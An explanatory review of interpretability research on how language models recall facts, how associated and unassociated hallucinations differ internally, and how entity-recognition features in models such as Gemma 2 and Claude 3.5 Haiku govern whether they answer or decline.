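# Knowledge and belief in language models: how interpretability research defines and detects them

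## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Models are trained on very large collections of writing, from which they absorb a great deal of factual information. For example, almost any of them will continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". They also produce fluent but false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model while it computes an answer, and some researchers in the field study whether a model's internal activity differs between true and false answers. If it does, a detector could flag a false answer before anyone relies on it. Researchers train such detectors on answers they have labeled as known or fabricated, but they disagree about what "known" should mean.

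Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, illustrate the difficulty with the prompts "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may complete both with "Chicago". Cheang and colleagues count the first completion as true and the second as false, since Obama was born in Honolulu. Text about Obama often mentions Chicago, so training leaves a strong association between the two names in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the model can use that one association for both answers. Obama actually took his degrees in New York and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, but he taught law in Chicago, so the example works if "taught law" replaces "studied". It is only an illustration; the paper's experiments used questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth.

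### Four kinds of answer

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. It may recall the object, which means drawing on an association about that subject stored in its weights. Or it may guess, which means producing an answer of the right type (a city, say) with little use of stored information about the subject. Either process can produce a true or a false answer.

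| | Recalled | Guessed |
|---|---|---|
| True | Obama taught law in Chicago: the answer comes from a stored link between Obama and Chicago | Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden: the answer comes from the Swedish sound of the name |
| False | Obama was born in Chicago: the answer comes from the same stored link | Brenda Johnston was born in Portland: the answer is a plausible city for someone the model has no information about |

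The Lindgren example comes from Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, who set out to separate right answers that a model had memorised from right answers that it reached some other way. They use "guesswork" only for unstable answers, the kind that change when someone rewords the question, and "heuristics recall" for confident answers that rest on a shallow cue such as a name. Both count as guesses in the table, because neither draws on information about the particular person. Such answers are common. Earlier researchers had studied recall using 1,209 prompts that the model GPT-2 XL completed correctly, on the assumption that it was recalling facts. When Saynova and colleagues went through them, they judged that 510 probably rested on shallow cues, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised the fact. (The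 two counts may overlap.)

Suppose one researcher defines knowledge by accuracy, so that a model knows whatever it gets right, and another defines it by mechanism, so that a model knows whatever it recalls. Both will say that the model knows where Obama taught law and does not know where Brenda Johnston was born. They will disagree about Lindgren, because the model answers correctly without recall, which counts as knowledge only under the accuracy definition. They will also disagree about Obama's birthplace, which counts as knowledge only under the mechanism definition because the model uses recall but answers incorrectly.

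Few people would say that a model "knows" that Obama was born in Chicago, so a researcher who prefers the mechanism definition can add that the answer must also be true. This fixes the definition but doesn't help the detector. Labels based on truth still put the two Obama answers in opposite classes, although the model may have computed them in nearly the same way, and still put the Lindgren guess in the same class as real recall. A detector trained on these labels has to rely on whatever internal difference correlates with them, which may have little to do with truth.

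Cheang and colleagues label only three of the four cases. They split false answers into associated hallucinations, which depend strongly on stored associations with the subject, and unassociated hallucinations, which depend on them only a little. They put all correct answers in one class, whether the model recalled the answer or got it right by luck. To keep lucky answers rare, they left out relations such as country of citizenship, where the model could often guess the answer from a name.

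### What happens between the prompt and the answer

Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this design in detail. The prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of" is enough to illustrate its parts.

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so " Obama" and " born" might each be one token. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers, and each vector holds 4,096 numbers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. For instance, the hidden state for " Obama" at layer 10 is the list of 4,096 numbers for that token after ten layers have revised it.

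Each layer makes two additions to a hidden state h:

- h ← h + attention(h and the hidden states of earlier tokens)
- h ← h + MLP(h)

Attention moves information between tokens. It takes a weighted sum over the current token and the ones before it, so the hidden state at "of", where the model must produce its answer, can pick up information from the hidden state at " Obama". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which Ferrando and colleagues call a feedforward network, works on one token at a time. Many researchers describe it as a kind of memory, in which one set of weights responds to patterns in the hidden state and another adds information when a pattern matches. A hidden state representing Obama may then gain information linked with Chicago or Honolulu.

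After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary being the next one. In an invented example, it might give " Chicago" 0.4 and " Honolulu" 0.3. The software running the model picks a token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the procedure. Training rewards good predictions of text but never explicitly requires the model to record whether a prediction is true. For this reason, Cheang and colleagues doubt that the internal signals other researchers have found are signals of truth.

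### How researchers look inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states. To build one that detects hallucinations, they might collect the hidden states at the end of 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 false ones, then fit a weight for each number in a hidden state so that the weighted sum is high for false answers and low for correct ones. A successful probe shows that a property is decodable, meaning that researchers can recover it from the hidden states this way. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method's record and limitations in *Probing Classifiers*.

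A causal intervention changes or blocks part of a model's computation to see how this affects the output. For example, a researcher can stop the token "of" from receiving information from "Barack Obama" and check whether the probability of " Chicago" drops sharply. If it does, the answer depended on that information. In causal tracing, another kind of intervention, the researcher corrupts the representation of the subject (here, "Barack Obama"), then restores hidden states one position at a time to find which ones bring back the original answer.

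Neither kind of intervention cleanly separates recalling a fact from guessing it based on a name. A model could guess that Astrid Lindgren was Swedish because her name sounds Swedish. That cue reaches the end of the prompt from the same tokens as any stored fact about her, so blocking those tokens removes both.

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, the best probe that Cheang and colleagues tested reached 0.93 when the false answers were unassociated hallucinations and 0.69 when they were associated ones. A simpler signal, the probability that the model gave to its own answer, scored 0.49 on associated hallucinations, which is no better than chance.

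All of this requires access to a model's weights or hidden states. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models (ones anyone can download) with roughly 1 to 70 billion weights. Outsiders can't easily check whether the findings carry over to the largest commercial systems.

### Knowledge, belief and decodable information

In ordinary usage, and for most philosophers, knowledge implies truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example that many people were sure Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 US presidential election, but nobody knew she would, because she lost. Most philosophers also deny that a lucky guess is knowledge, so they would say a model has knowledge only in the top left cell of the table, if at all.

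Beliefs can be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case, and people often take false things to be the case. A false belief is still faulty, though. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* points out that there is something wrong with believing that snow is black, but not with imagining it. "Belief" may therefore be a better word than "knowledge" for what a model has when it recalls the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago, although on many accounts a stored representation counts as a belief only if the system also uses it in the right ways, for instance in drawing conclusions.

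Decodable information is weaker than either. An engineer can work out from the vibration of a car how fast it is going, but the vibration isn't what drives the wheels. In the same way, a probe may recover something from a hidden state that has no influence on the model's answer. (Researchers also describe facts as "encoded", meaning that the weights store them according to some test, and the tests differ from study to study.)

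Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe detects and what affects a model's answer in one case. They applied an existing truth probe to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, which was instructed to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They then broke the model's hidden states down into 16,384 components and ranked these by how closely each one lined up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. Only two components were in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing components that ranked high on both flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

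The gap shrank to 12% versus 8.5% when they ranked the components on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. So the model made some use of the components that mattered only to the probe. The result comes from one probe on one model, but it is enough to show that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses.

### Another meaning of "belief state"

Some interpretability papers study processes that emit symbols while moving between conditions an observer cannot see. They use "belief state" to mean the probability that an ideal observer assigns to each condition, given the symbols so far. One process in Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1). If an observer arrives at an unknown moment and sees a 1, the odds are two to one that the random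 digit comes next, because the fixed step always produces a 1 and the random step does so half the time. If the next digit is also 1, it must have been the random one, so a 0 follows. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on simple processes with three to five conditions and recovered the belief states from the models' hidden states with linear regression. In later work, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five independent processes at once and found that a transformer tracked each separately, using about 10 dimensions where a joint representation would need 242. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six pretrained language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion weights, which received the symbols only in the prompt. Linear probes accounted for 83%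 to 99% of the variation in the belief states, and when the researchers substituted a different belief state, the models' predictions generally shifted to match it. Here too, a model may not use information that can be decoded from it. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found information in early layers that later computation bypassed. A model can represent this kind of belief state very accurately without taking any statement about the world to be true. From here on, "belief" means belief about a fact, such as where Obama was born.

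## How a model recalls a fact, and how false answers can take the same route

Researchers first worked out how models recall facts by studying correct answers. Later studies of false answers start from the account that Geva, Bastings and colleagues gave in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Geva's team used two older open models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion weights, 28 layers). Their prompts were unfinished statements such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". For each model, they kept about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

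### Three steps from the subject to the answer

In the early layers, MLPs build up information about the subject in the hidden state at the last token of its name ("Music", in this example). Attention doesn't reach later tokens, so that hidden state can't reflect the words "is owned by". It holds general information about Beats Music.

Geva and colleagues checked this with the logit lens, a technique that converts hidden states from the middle of the model into token probabilities as if they had come out of the last layer. For "Iron Man", the most probable tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Deleting what the early MLPs had added reduced this share by about 88%, while deleting what attention had added reduced it by less than 30%.

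Information about the relation then moves to the last token of the prompt ("by"). Finally, attention at that token uses the relation to extract the matching attribute ("Apple") from the subject's hidden state.

Geva and colleagues worked out the order of these steps by blocking attention. Attention gives each available token a score and converts the scores into weights, which control how much information passes from each token. Setting a token's score to minus infinity makes its weight 0, so nothing passes from it. Because information can still pass through the layers around a single blocked layer, they blocked several neighbouring layers at once (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J). Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this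 effect peaked at earlier layers.

To find where the answer appears, they applied the logit lens to what each attention and MLP layer added at the last token. In GPT-2 XL, the answer the model went on to give was the top token in at least one attention layer's addition for 68% of prompts, and in at least one MLP layer's addition for 31%. In the subject's own hidden state, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention was not just copying an answer that already stood out. Each attention layer consists of several "heads", which work in parallel and have separate weights. In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer, one head's weights linked the subject directly to it (39% in GPT-J). Facts therefore seem to be stored partly in attention weights as well as in MLPs.

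This account has gaps. For about a third of the correct answers, no attention layer visibly extracted the answer, and the logit lens gives only a rough reading of early layers. Some of the correct answers were also probably guesses. Saynova and colleagues later examined what appear to be the same 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and found hundreds of answers that probably rested on shallow cues.

Later researchers have divided the heads by what they do. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) describes mover heads, which attend to the subject and extract its attributes, relation heads, which attend to the relation and bring up many answers of the right type, and mixture heads, which attend to both. Given "The capital of France is", a mover head might add support for "Paris", "French" and "Europe", and a relation head for "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", so only "Paris" gains support from both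 heads.

The parts of a model that matter most for recall also differ between model families. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs matter most in GPT-based models, whereas attention matters more than MLPs in models based on Qwen, a Chinese family of open models. The three steps may still take place in Qwen models, but researchers can't assume that the same parts carry them out.

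### Where false answers go wrong

If recall happens in steps, it could fail at any of them. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, looked for the point of failure in three open models with 6 to 7 billion weights. For each false answer, they checked whether the true answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one MLP layer's output at the subject's last token. If it never ranked that high, they called the error an enrichment hallucination, because the model had not gathered the information it needed. Otherwise they called it an extraction hallucination, because the true answer was available but the model gave another.

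| Model | Enrichment hallucinations | Extraction hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7 billion weights) | 22% | 78% |
| Pythia (6.9 billion) | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 67% | 33% |

The split is approximate because the top 1% is a generous cutoff (320 tokens for Llama-2), but an intervention supported it. Yu and colleagues added noise to the subject until the model preferred the true answer, then swapped individual layers' outputs between the noisy run and the original one. Early MLPs mattered most for enrichment hallucinations, and upper attention layers mattered most for extraction hallucinations.

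The Obama example from the previous section looks like an extraction hallucination, in which a strong link to Chicago overrides an available link to Honolulu. Yu and colleagues measured such links by comparing the model's vectors for the subject and the answer before the first layer. In extraction hallucinations, the average link strength was 1.69 for the false answer and 1.17 for the true one. In enrichment hallucinations, the figures were 0.81 and 0.47. The false answer had the stronger link in both types, but both links were much stronger in extraction hallucinations.

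Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, traced errors to particular attention heads. They treated a model as a network of connections between heads and MLPs, removed connections one at a time, and kept those whose removal made the correct answer less likely. They call the remaining network a knowledge circuit. In GPT-2 medium, circuits with less than 10% of the connections retained over 70% of the full model's performance on the facts used to build them. When the model hallucinated, the circuit either had no effective mover head or had one that selected the wrong information. In the second case, the model produces the false answer using many of the same components it uses to recall a fact.

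Other evidence suggests that many false answers skip the extraction step. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, asked Llama-2-7B-chat about the same fact in several ways and studied the facts it got right in one wording and wrong in another. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". When given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information provided. When the model answered correctly, the probability of its output typically rose sharply around layer 20 of 32, which is consistent with the extraction step. Wrong outputs rarely showed this rise. Traces of them were often present from the first layers, before the model could have finished processing the question.

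Jiang and colleagues counted evasions and irrelevant replies as wrong outputs, along with false names. In a sample they sorted by hand, only slightly over half of the errors named an incorrect entity. Evasive replies are unlikely to involve an extraction step, so the study's averages may understate how often false names involve one.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, also compared successful and failed prompts for the same fact, in eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They took the successful run's hidden state at the last token, three quarters of the way through the layers, and inserted it into the failing run. This produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases across the models. Inserting a hidden state from a successful answer to a different question did so in at most 12% of cases. The successful and failing runs must therefore have already differed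 in something specific to the fact by that point in the layers. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 18 to 45 pairs of prompts per model.

These studies focus mostly on why the model missed the true answer and less on where the false answer came from. A model can miss the true answer because it used the wrong association or because it had no relevant association to use.

### Sorting false answers by their dependence on the subject

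Associations in training data can cause false answers. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* by inventing profiles of 20,000 people and training small models on half of them. They linked each surname to particular attributes, such as a birth city. They set the probability that a person had the attribute linked to their surname, and otherwise assigned it at random. As they raised this probability, the models gave more confident false answers that followed the surname pattern. The researchers found a related pattern in four much larger models, including GPT-5. When the entities in a question and in the model's answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, the model repeated its answer more consistently, even when it was wrong.

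Cheang and colleagues looked for such errors in ordinary models to compare them with correct recall. They used two open models released in 2024, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into prompts such as "The name of the father of [subject] is" and "The birth date of [subject] is". Each model always gave its most probable continuation. A program compared each answer with the database and passed unclear cases to another language model to judge.

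The correct answers formed one group. To divide the false ones, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's tokens, much as Geva and colleagues had, and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. If P is the original set of probabilities and Q is the set after blocking, let M be their average, M = ½(P + Q). Then:

- JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)
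- KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / M(x)], summed over every token x

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. With base-2 logarithms, JS is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when no token has a nonzero probability in both.

Suppose a model chooses between only two names and gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Blocking its access to the subject's name changes these to 0.2 and 0.8. The average M is (0.5, 0.5), and KL(P ‖ M) = 0.8 log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.28. By symmetry, KL(Q ‖ M) is the same, so JS is also about 0.28. For another subject, blocking moves the probabilities only from (0.30, 0.70) to (0.25, 0.75), and JS is about 0.002. In this case the model gives nearly the same probabilities with or without access to the subject's name.

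Cheang and colleagues classify a false answer as an associated hallucination if its JS divergence is larger than the mean over all correct answers, and as an unassociated hallucination otherwise. If the mean were 0.1 and both toy answers were false, the first would be associated and the second unassociated.

This rule is stricter than the names suggest. Every associated hallucination depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. A false answer just below that average goes into the unassociated group, even though it depends on the subject about as much as a typical correct answer. The threshold applies only to false answers, so correct answers with small shifts stay in the correct group.

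Yu and colleagues also divided hallucinations differently, by whether the true answer became available inside the model, while Cheang and colleagues divide them by how much the output depended on the subject. For example, a model might have a strong link between Obama and Chicago but no usable link between Obama and Honolulu. If it answered "Chicago" when asked where Obama was born, Yu and colleagues would call this an enrichment hallucination, and Cheang and colleagues would call it an associated hallucination.

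### How the three groups compare

Cheang and colleagues compared the groups at each stage of recall. In Geva and colleagues' original account of the last stage, attention extracts the answer as it carries the subject's information to the last token. Cheang and colleagues describe this stage slightly differently, with upper layers extracting the answer after attention has carried the information there. The table gives their main measurements for LLaMA-3-8B. Mistral showed similar patterns.

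| Measurement | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the subject's hidden states, relative to correct answers (layers 10–15) | 1 | About 1 | About 0.95 |
| Similarity of last-token hidden states within the group (layer 25) | About 0.2 | About 0.2 | About 0.5 |
| Entropy of the output | Low | Low | High |
| Share of answers about the least popular subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
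| Share of answers about the most popular subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The length, or norm, of a hidden state is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. MLPs tend to add longer vectors when their input lines up well with the patterns stored in their weights during training, so a short hidden state suggests an unfamiliar subject. Cheang and colleagues confirmed that subjects in the unassociated group lined up less well with the MLP weights. The 5% gap in length is small, but it appeared in nearly all layers.

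The similarity measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In early layers, the last-token hidden states in every group were very similar (about 0.9) because many prompts share wording. They then spread apart as information about different subjects arrived, but much less so in the unassociated group, where less of that information reached the last token.

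Two groups can be equally spread out and still occupy different places, so Cheang and colleagues also measured overlap with the silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 when groups are well separated and near 0 when they overlap. It was 0.40 for unassociated hallucinations against correct answers, but only 0.002 for associated ones. The coefficient could miss a small but consistent difference between associated hallucinations and correct answers, because it gives weight to every difference between hidden states, and most of those have to do with who the subject is. The best probe's AUROC of 0.69 on the same two groups suggests that there is such a difference.

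Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. If it gives each of 16 names the same chance, the entropy is 4 bits; if it gives one name 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is about 0.5 bits. For both correct answers and associated hallucinations, the model concentrated its probability on a few tokens. Yu and colleagues offer weaker support for this pattern. They write that their models were less certain in enrichment hallucinations, but the average entropy they report is slightly lower for these (4.54) than for extraction hallucinations (4.76), which indicates slightly more certainty.

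### Popular subjects

Cheang and colleagues estimated a subject's popularity from its monthly Wikipedia page views. For the least popular subjects, nearly every answer was an unassociated hallucination. For the most popular, about half of the answers were correct, and 29% of the false answers were associated hallucinations. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated hallucinations could therefore be a substantial share of the errors they see.

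*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was true, then blocked attention from the key words of the question. The probes' predictions changed for some questions but not others. The questions where they changed tended to involve more popular entities, and the models answered them more accurately. The experiment measured changes in the probes' predictions, not in the models' answers, so it supports Cheang and colleagues only indirectly.

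Jiang and colleagues found no significant link between a subject's popularity and the kind of error the model made. The two results are compatible because this study included only facts that the model could supply in some wording, which leaves out most cases where the model has no information at all.

As the previous section noted, blocking a name removes the clues in it along with any stored facts, so the method could label a false guess based on the name as an associated hallucination. The surname patterns that Wang and colleagues planted would cause this confusion. But the popularity figures suggest that clues in a name were rarely enough to push an answer over the threshold in this dataset, because obscure people's names contain clues too, and only 1% of the answers about the least popular subjects were associated hallucinations.

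### What the labelling builds in

Some of these similarities follow from how Cheang and colleagues formed the groups. They classified hallucinations as associated when blocking attention strongly changed the model's output, so attention is expected to carry a lot of information from the subject in that group. They acknowledge this and cite as independent evidence two other interventions, corrupting the hidden states at the subject's tokens and corrupting the hidden state at the last token. Both strongly changed the output for correct answers and associated hallucinations, at similar layers, and changed it less for unassociated hallucinations.

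The subject-token result is less independent of the attention-blocking result than it looks. In the prompts, the subject comes just before the final word, "is", so information about the subject can reach the answer only through attention from "is" to the subject's tokens. Corrupting those tokens changes the information, and blocking attention stops it from getting through, so if one intervention strongly affects an answer, the other usually will too. Corrupting the last token is a better check because it interferes with the computation after the information has arrived.

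The entropy and similarity results have a milder version of the same problem. When researchers block the subject, the model can only guess names that are common in general, so it spreads its probability widely. If blocking changes an output a lot, the original output was probably concentrated. Similarly, last-token hidden states will stay close together in a group that the researchers selected for receiving little information about the subject.

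The labelling doesn't guarantee the results on popularity or on the length of the subject's hidden states, so these results are the cleanest evidence that associated hallucinations concern subjects about which the model has stored information. They don't show that the model used this information in the same way as it does for correct answers. Popular subjects may have longer hidden states regardless of how the model uses them, and both correct answers and associated hallucinations are mostly about popular subjects. Comparing lengths among only the most popular subjects, where a third of the answers were unassociated hallucinations, would help to show whether the difference in length reflects popularity or the use of stored information.

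### Whether similar flow means the same computation

Cheang and colleagues conclude that associated hallucinations arise through the same internal mechanisms as correct recall. Their measurements support a weaker claim, that both depend on the subject to a similar degree and at similar layers. JS divergence measures how far the probabilities move but not which tokens they move between, so the result would still be 0.28 if the two names in the toy case swapped places. Two answers could depend equally on the name "Obama" while different heads read different information from it.

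The computations behind true and false answers might differ in how they use the relation. When a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a strong mover head may be bringing up places linked with Obama while the heads that respond to "born" contribute too little. When the model correctly says that he taught law in Chicago, both kinds of head may contribute. Blocking only the subject could produce similar shifts in both cases, but blocking the relation or measuring each head separately might distinguish the cases.

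Closer studies of the internal computation give some reason to expect differences between false answers and correct recall. The faulty mover heads that Yao and colleagues describe mean that an error can share most of a circuit with correct recall but differ at one component. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compared activity in groups of components that it associates with functions such as retrieval and verification, though these labels are interpretations. When the model hallucinated on ordinary factual questions, retrieval remained active, but activity across the groups was less coordinated than in truthful answers. On questions designed to invite common misconceptions, which are probably closer to associated hallucinations, the paper attributes errors to weak monitoring of misleading premises and retrieved associations.

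*Look Before You Leap* (2026) also reports a difference in how strongly true and false answers engaged the same layers. It identified the layers most engaged in producing facts in versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions, and tracked a signal from those layers. The signal was near zero for words such as "the" and higher for names and numbers, whether true or false, but it spiked abnormally more often for hallucinated tokens.

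None of these studies sorts false answers by how much they depend on the subject, so none directly tests whether associated hallucinations and correct answers share a circuit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features contribute to an output. It edits one fact in a model, rebuilds the graph and looks for the features that changed, since these are likely to carry the fact. Researchers could adapt this method by comparing the graphs for a correct answer and an associated hallucination about the same person to see whether the same features carry both.

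## How a model registers whether it recognises a subject

Cheang and colleagues found that nearly every answer about the least popular subjects was an unassociated hallucination. A model could avoid many of these errors by declining to answer, but it needs an internal signal that distinguishes names it has information about from names it doesn't. Researchers call this distinction recognition, and they have found signals for it in several models. By changing these signals, they can make a model decline a question it would have answered, or answer one it would have declined. But a model can recognise a name and still lack the particular fact someone asks for.

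### Features for known and unknown names

Much of this research relies on sparse autoencoders. A hidden state mixes many pieces of information, and a single number in it rarely means anything on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of directions:

- x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

The directions (d₁, d₂, …) and the constant b stay the same for every hidden state, while the amounts (a₁, a₂, …) change with the input. There are far more directions than numbers in x. Training penalises errors in the sum and every amount above zero, so only a few directions contribute to any one hidden state. Researchers call each direction a feature and say it "fires" when its amount is above zero. They work out what a feature represents from the text on which it fires. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to a hidden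 state, x ← x + αd.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata and prompted the models for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a song's artist. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that an entity can end up in the wrong group if the model guesses correctly by luck or if the questions miss what it has stored about the entity.

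For each feature, the researchers calculated a separation score, which is the share of known entities on which it fires minus the share of unknown ones. A feature that fires on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown players would score 0.85. For features that mark unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. To find features that worked for every type of entity, they picked the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The best known-entity feature fired on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the best unknown-entity feature fired on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

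The features are far from perfect detectors. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature fired on 53% of the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the known-entity feature fired on 6%. At least 41% of the titles therefore activated neither feature.

The features might instead track something simpler than recognition, such as how predictable the words are. The end of a famous title is easy to predict from its beginning, so a feature that responds to predictable words would fire on famous titles too. Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the features and the predictability of each token. The highest was 0.067, for the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B. But that feature fires on only 0.6% of tokens, which keeps any such correlation low. If the feature were simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens it fires on are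 nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The unknown-entity feature in the same model showed no correlation, so this doubt applies much less to it.

### Steering a model to decline or invent

Gemma 2 comes in a base version, which continues text, and a chat version, which Google trained to hold conversations and to decline some questions it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base version and then used them to steer the chat version. They tested Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it already declined. When they raised the unknown-entity feature, it declined almost all of them, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. When they changed the weights so that no layer could write in that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. The chat training seems to have taught the model to use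 a signal that the base version already had.

Raising the known-entity feature had a smaller effect. It led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player the model had previously declined to discuss. But across the 100 questions, refusals fell only slightly, and in Llama 3.1 8B they did not fall at all.

The researchers also steered the model very strongly, adding vectors about twice as long as its hidden states, and the output was sometimes odd. In one example, the model declined to say where the player Leo Barnhorst was born when α was 200, 300 or 400, but at 500 it replied that he was a professional soccer player.

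In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) steered Gemma-4-12B along a single direction that tracks familiarity. Steering one way raised refusals about well-known subjects from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way cut refusals about unknown subjects from 73% to zero. Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the study's twelve models that declined questions without steering.

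### How the unknown-entity feature weakens recall

In the last step of recall, attention heads at the end of the prompt extract an attribute from the subject's hidden state. Ferrando and colleagues found two such heads in Gemma 2 2B that mattered for every type of entity. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one added support for "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and the other for "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attended more to known entities than to unknown ones.

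An attention head weights each token by how well a vector computed at the current position, the query, matches a vector computed from that token's hidden state, the key. The unknown-entity feature is part of the subject's hidden state, so it can change the key and weaken the match. When the researchers added the feature, these heads attended less to the subject, even if the subject was well known. Adding the known-entity feature had the opposite effect.

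If less information leaves the subject, the answer will depend less on stored associations. This may partly explain why Cheang and colleagues saw so little subject information reach the last token in unassociated hallucinations, although neither study tested the connection. The effect on attention varies between models. Ferrando and colleagues compared the top unknown-entity feature with ten random features, and it lowered attention significantly more than nine of them in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama 3.1 8B, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 2 9B, the second-ranked feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the random features.

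### A default tendency to decline

Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, and described it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, March 2025). They used attribution graphs to trace which features influenced the first word of a reply.

One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model has no information about anyone of that name, and it apologised and declined to answer. The graph showed that features for the chat format directly supported a group of "can't answer" features, so the model's default is to decline any question in a chat. A group of "unknown name" features, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, added to this support. When the prompt asked about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known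 answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Training on ordinary text encourages guessing, since a sport nearly always comes next in such a sentence. The tendency to decline to answer comes from later training.

The researchers tested the circuit by steering its features. When they raised the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". But raising the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the effects required much stronger changes than occur naturally. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

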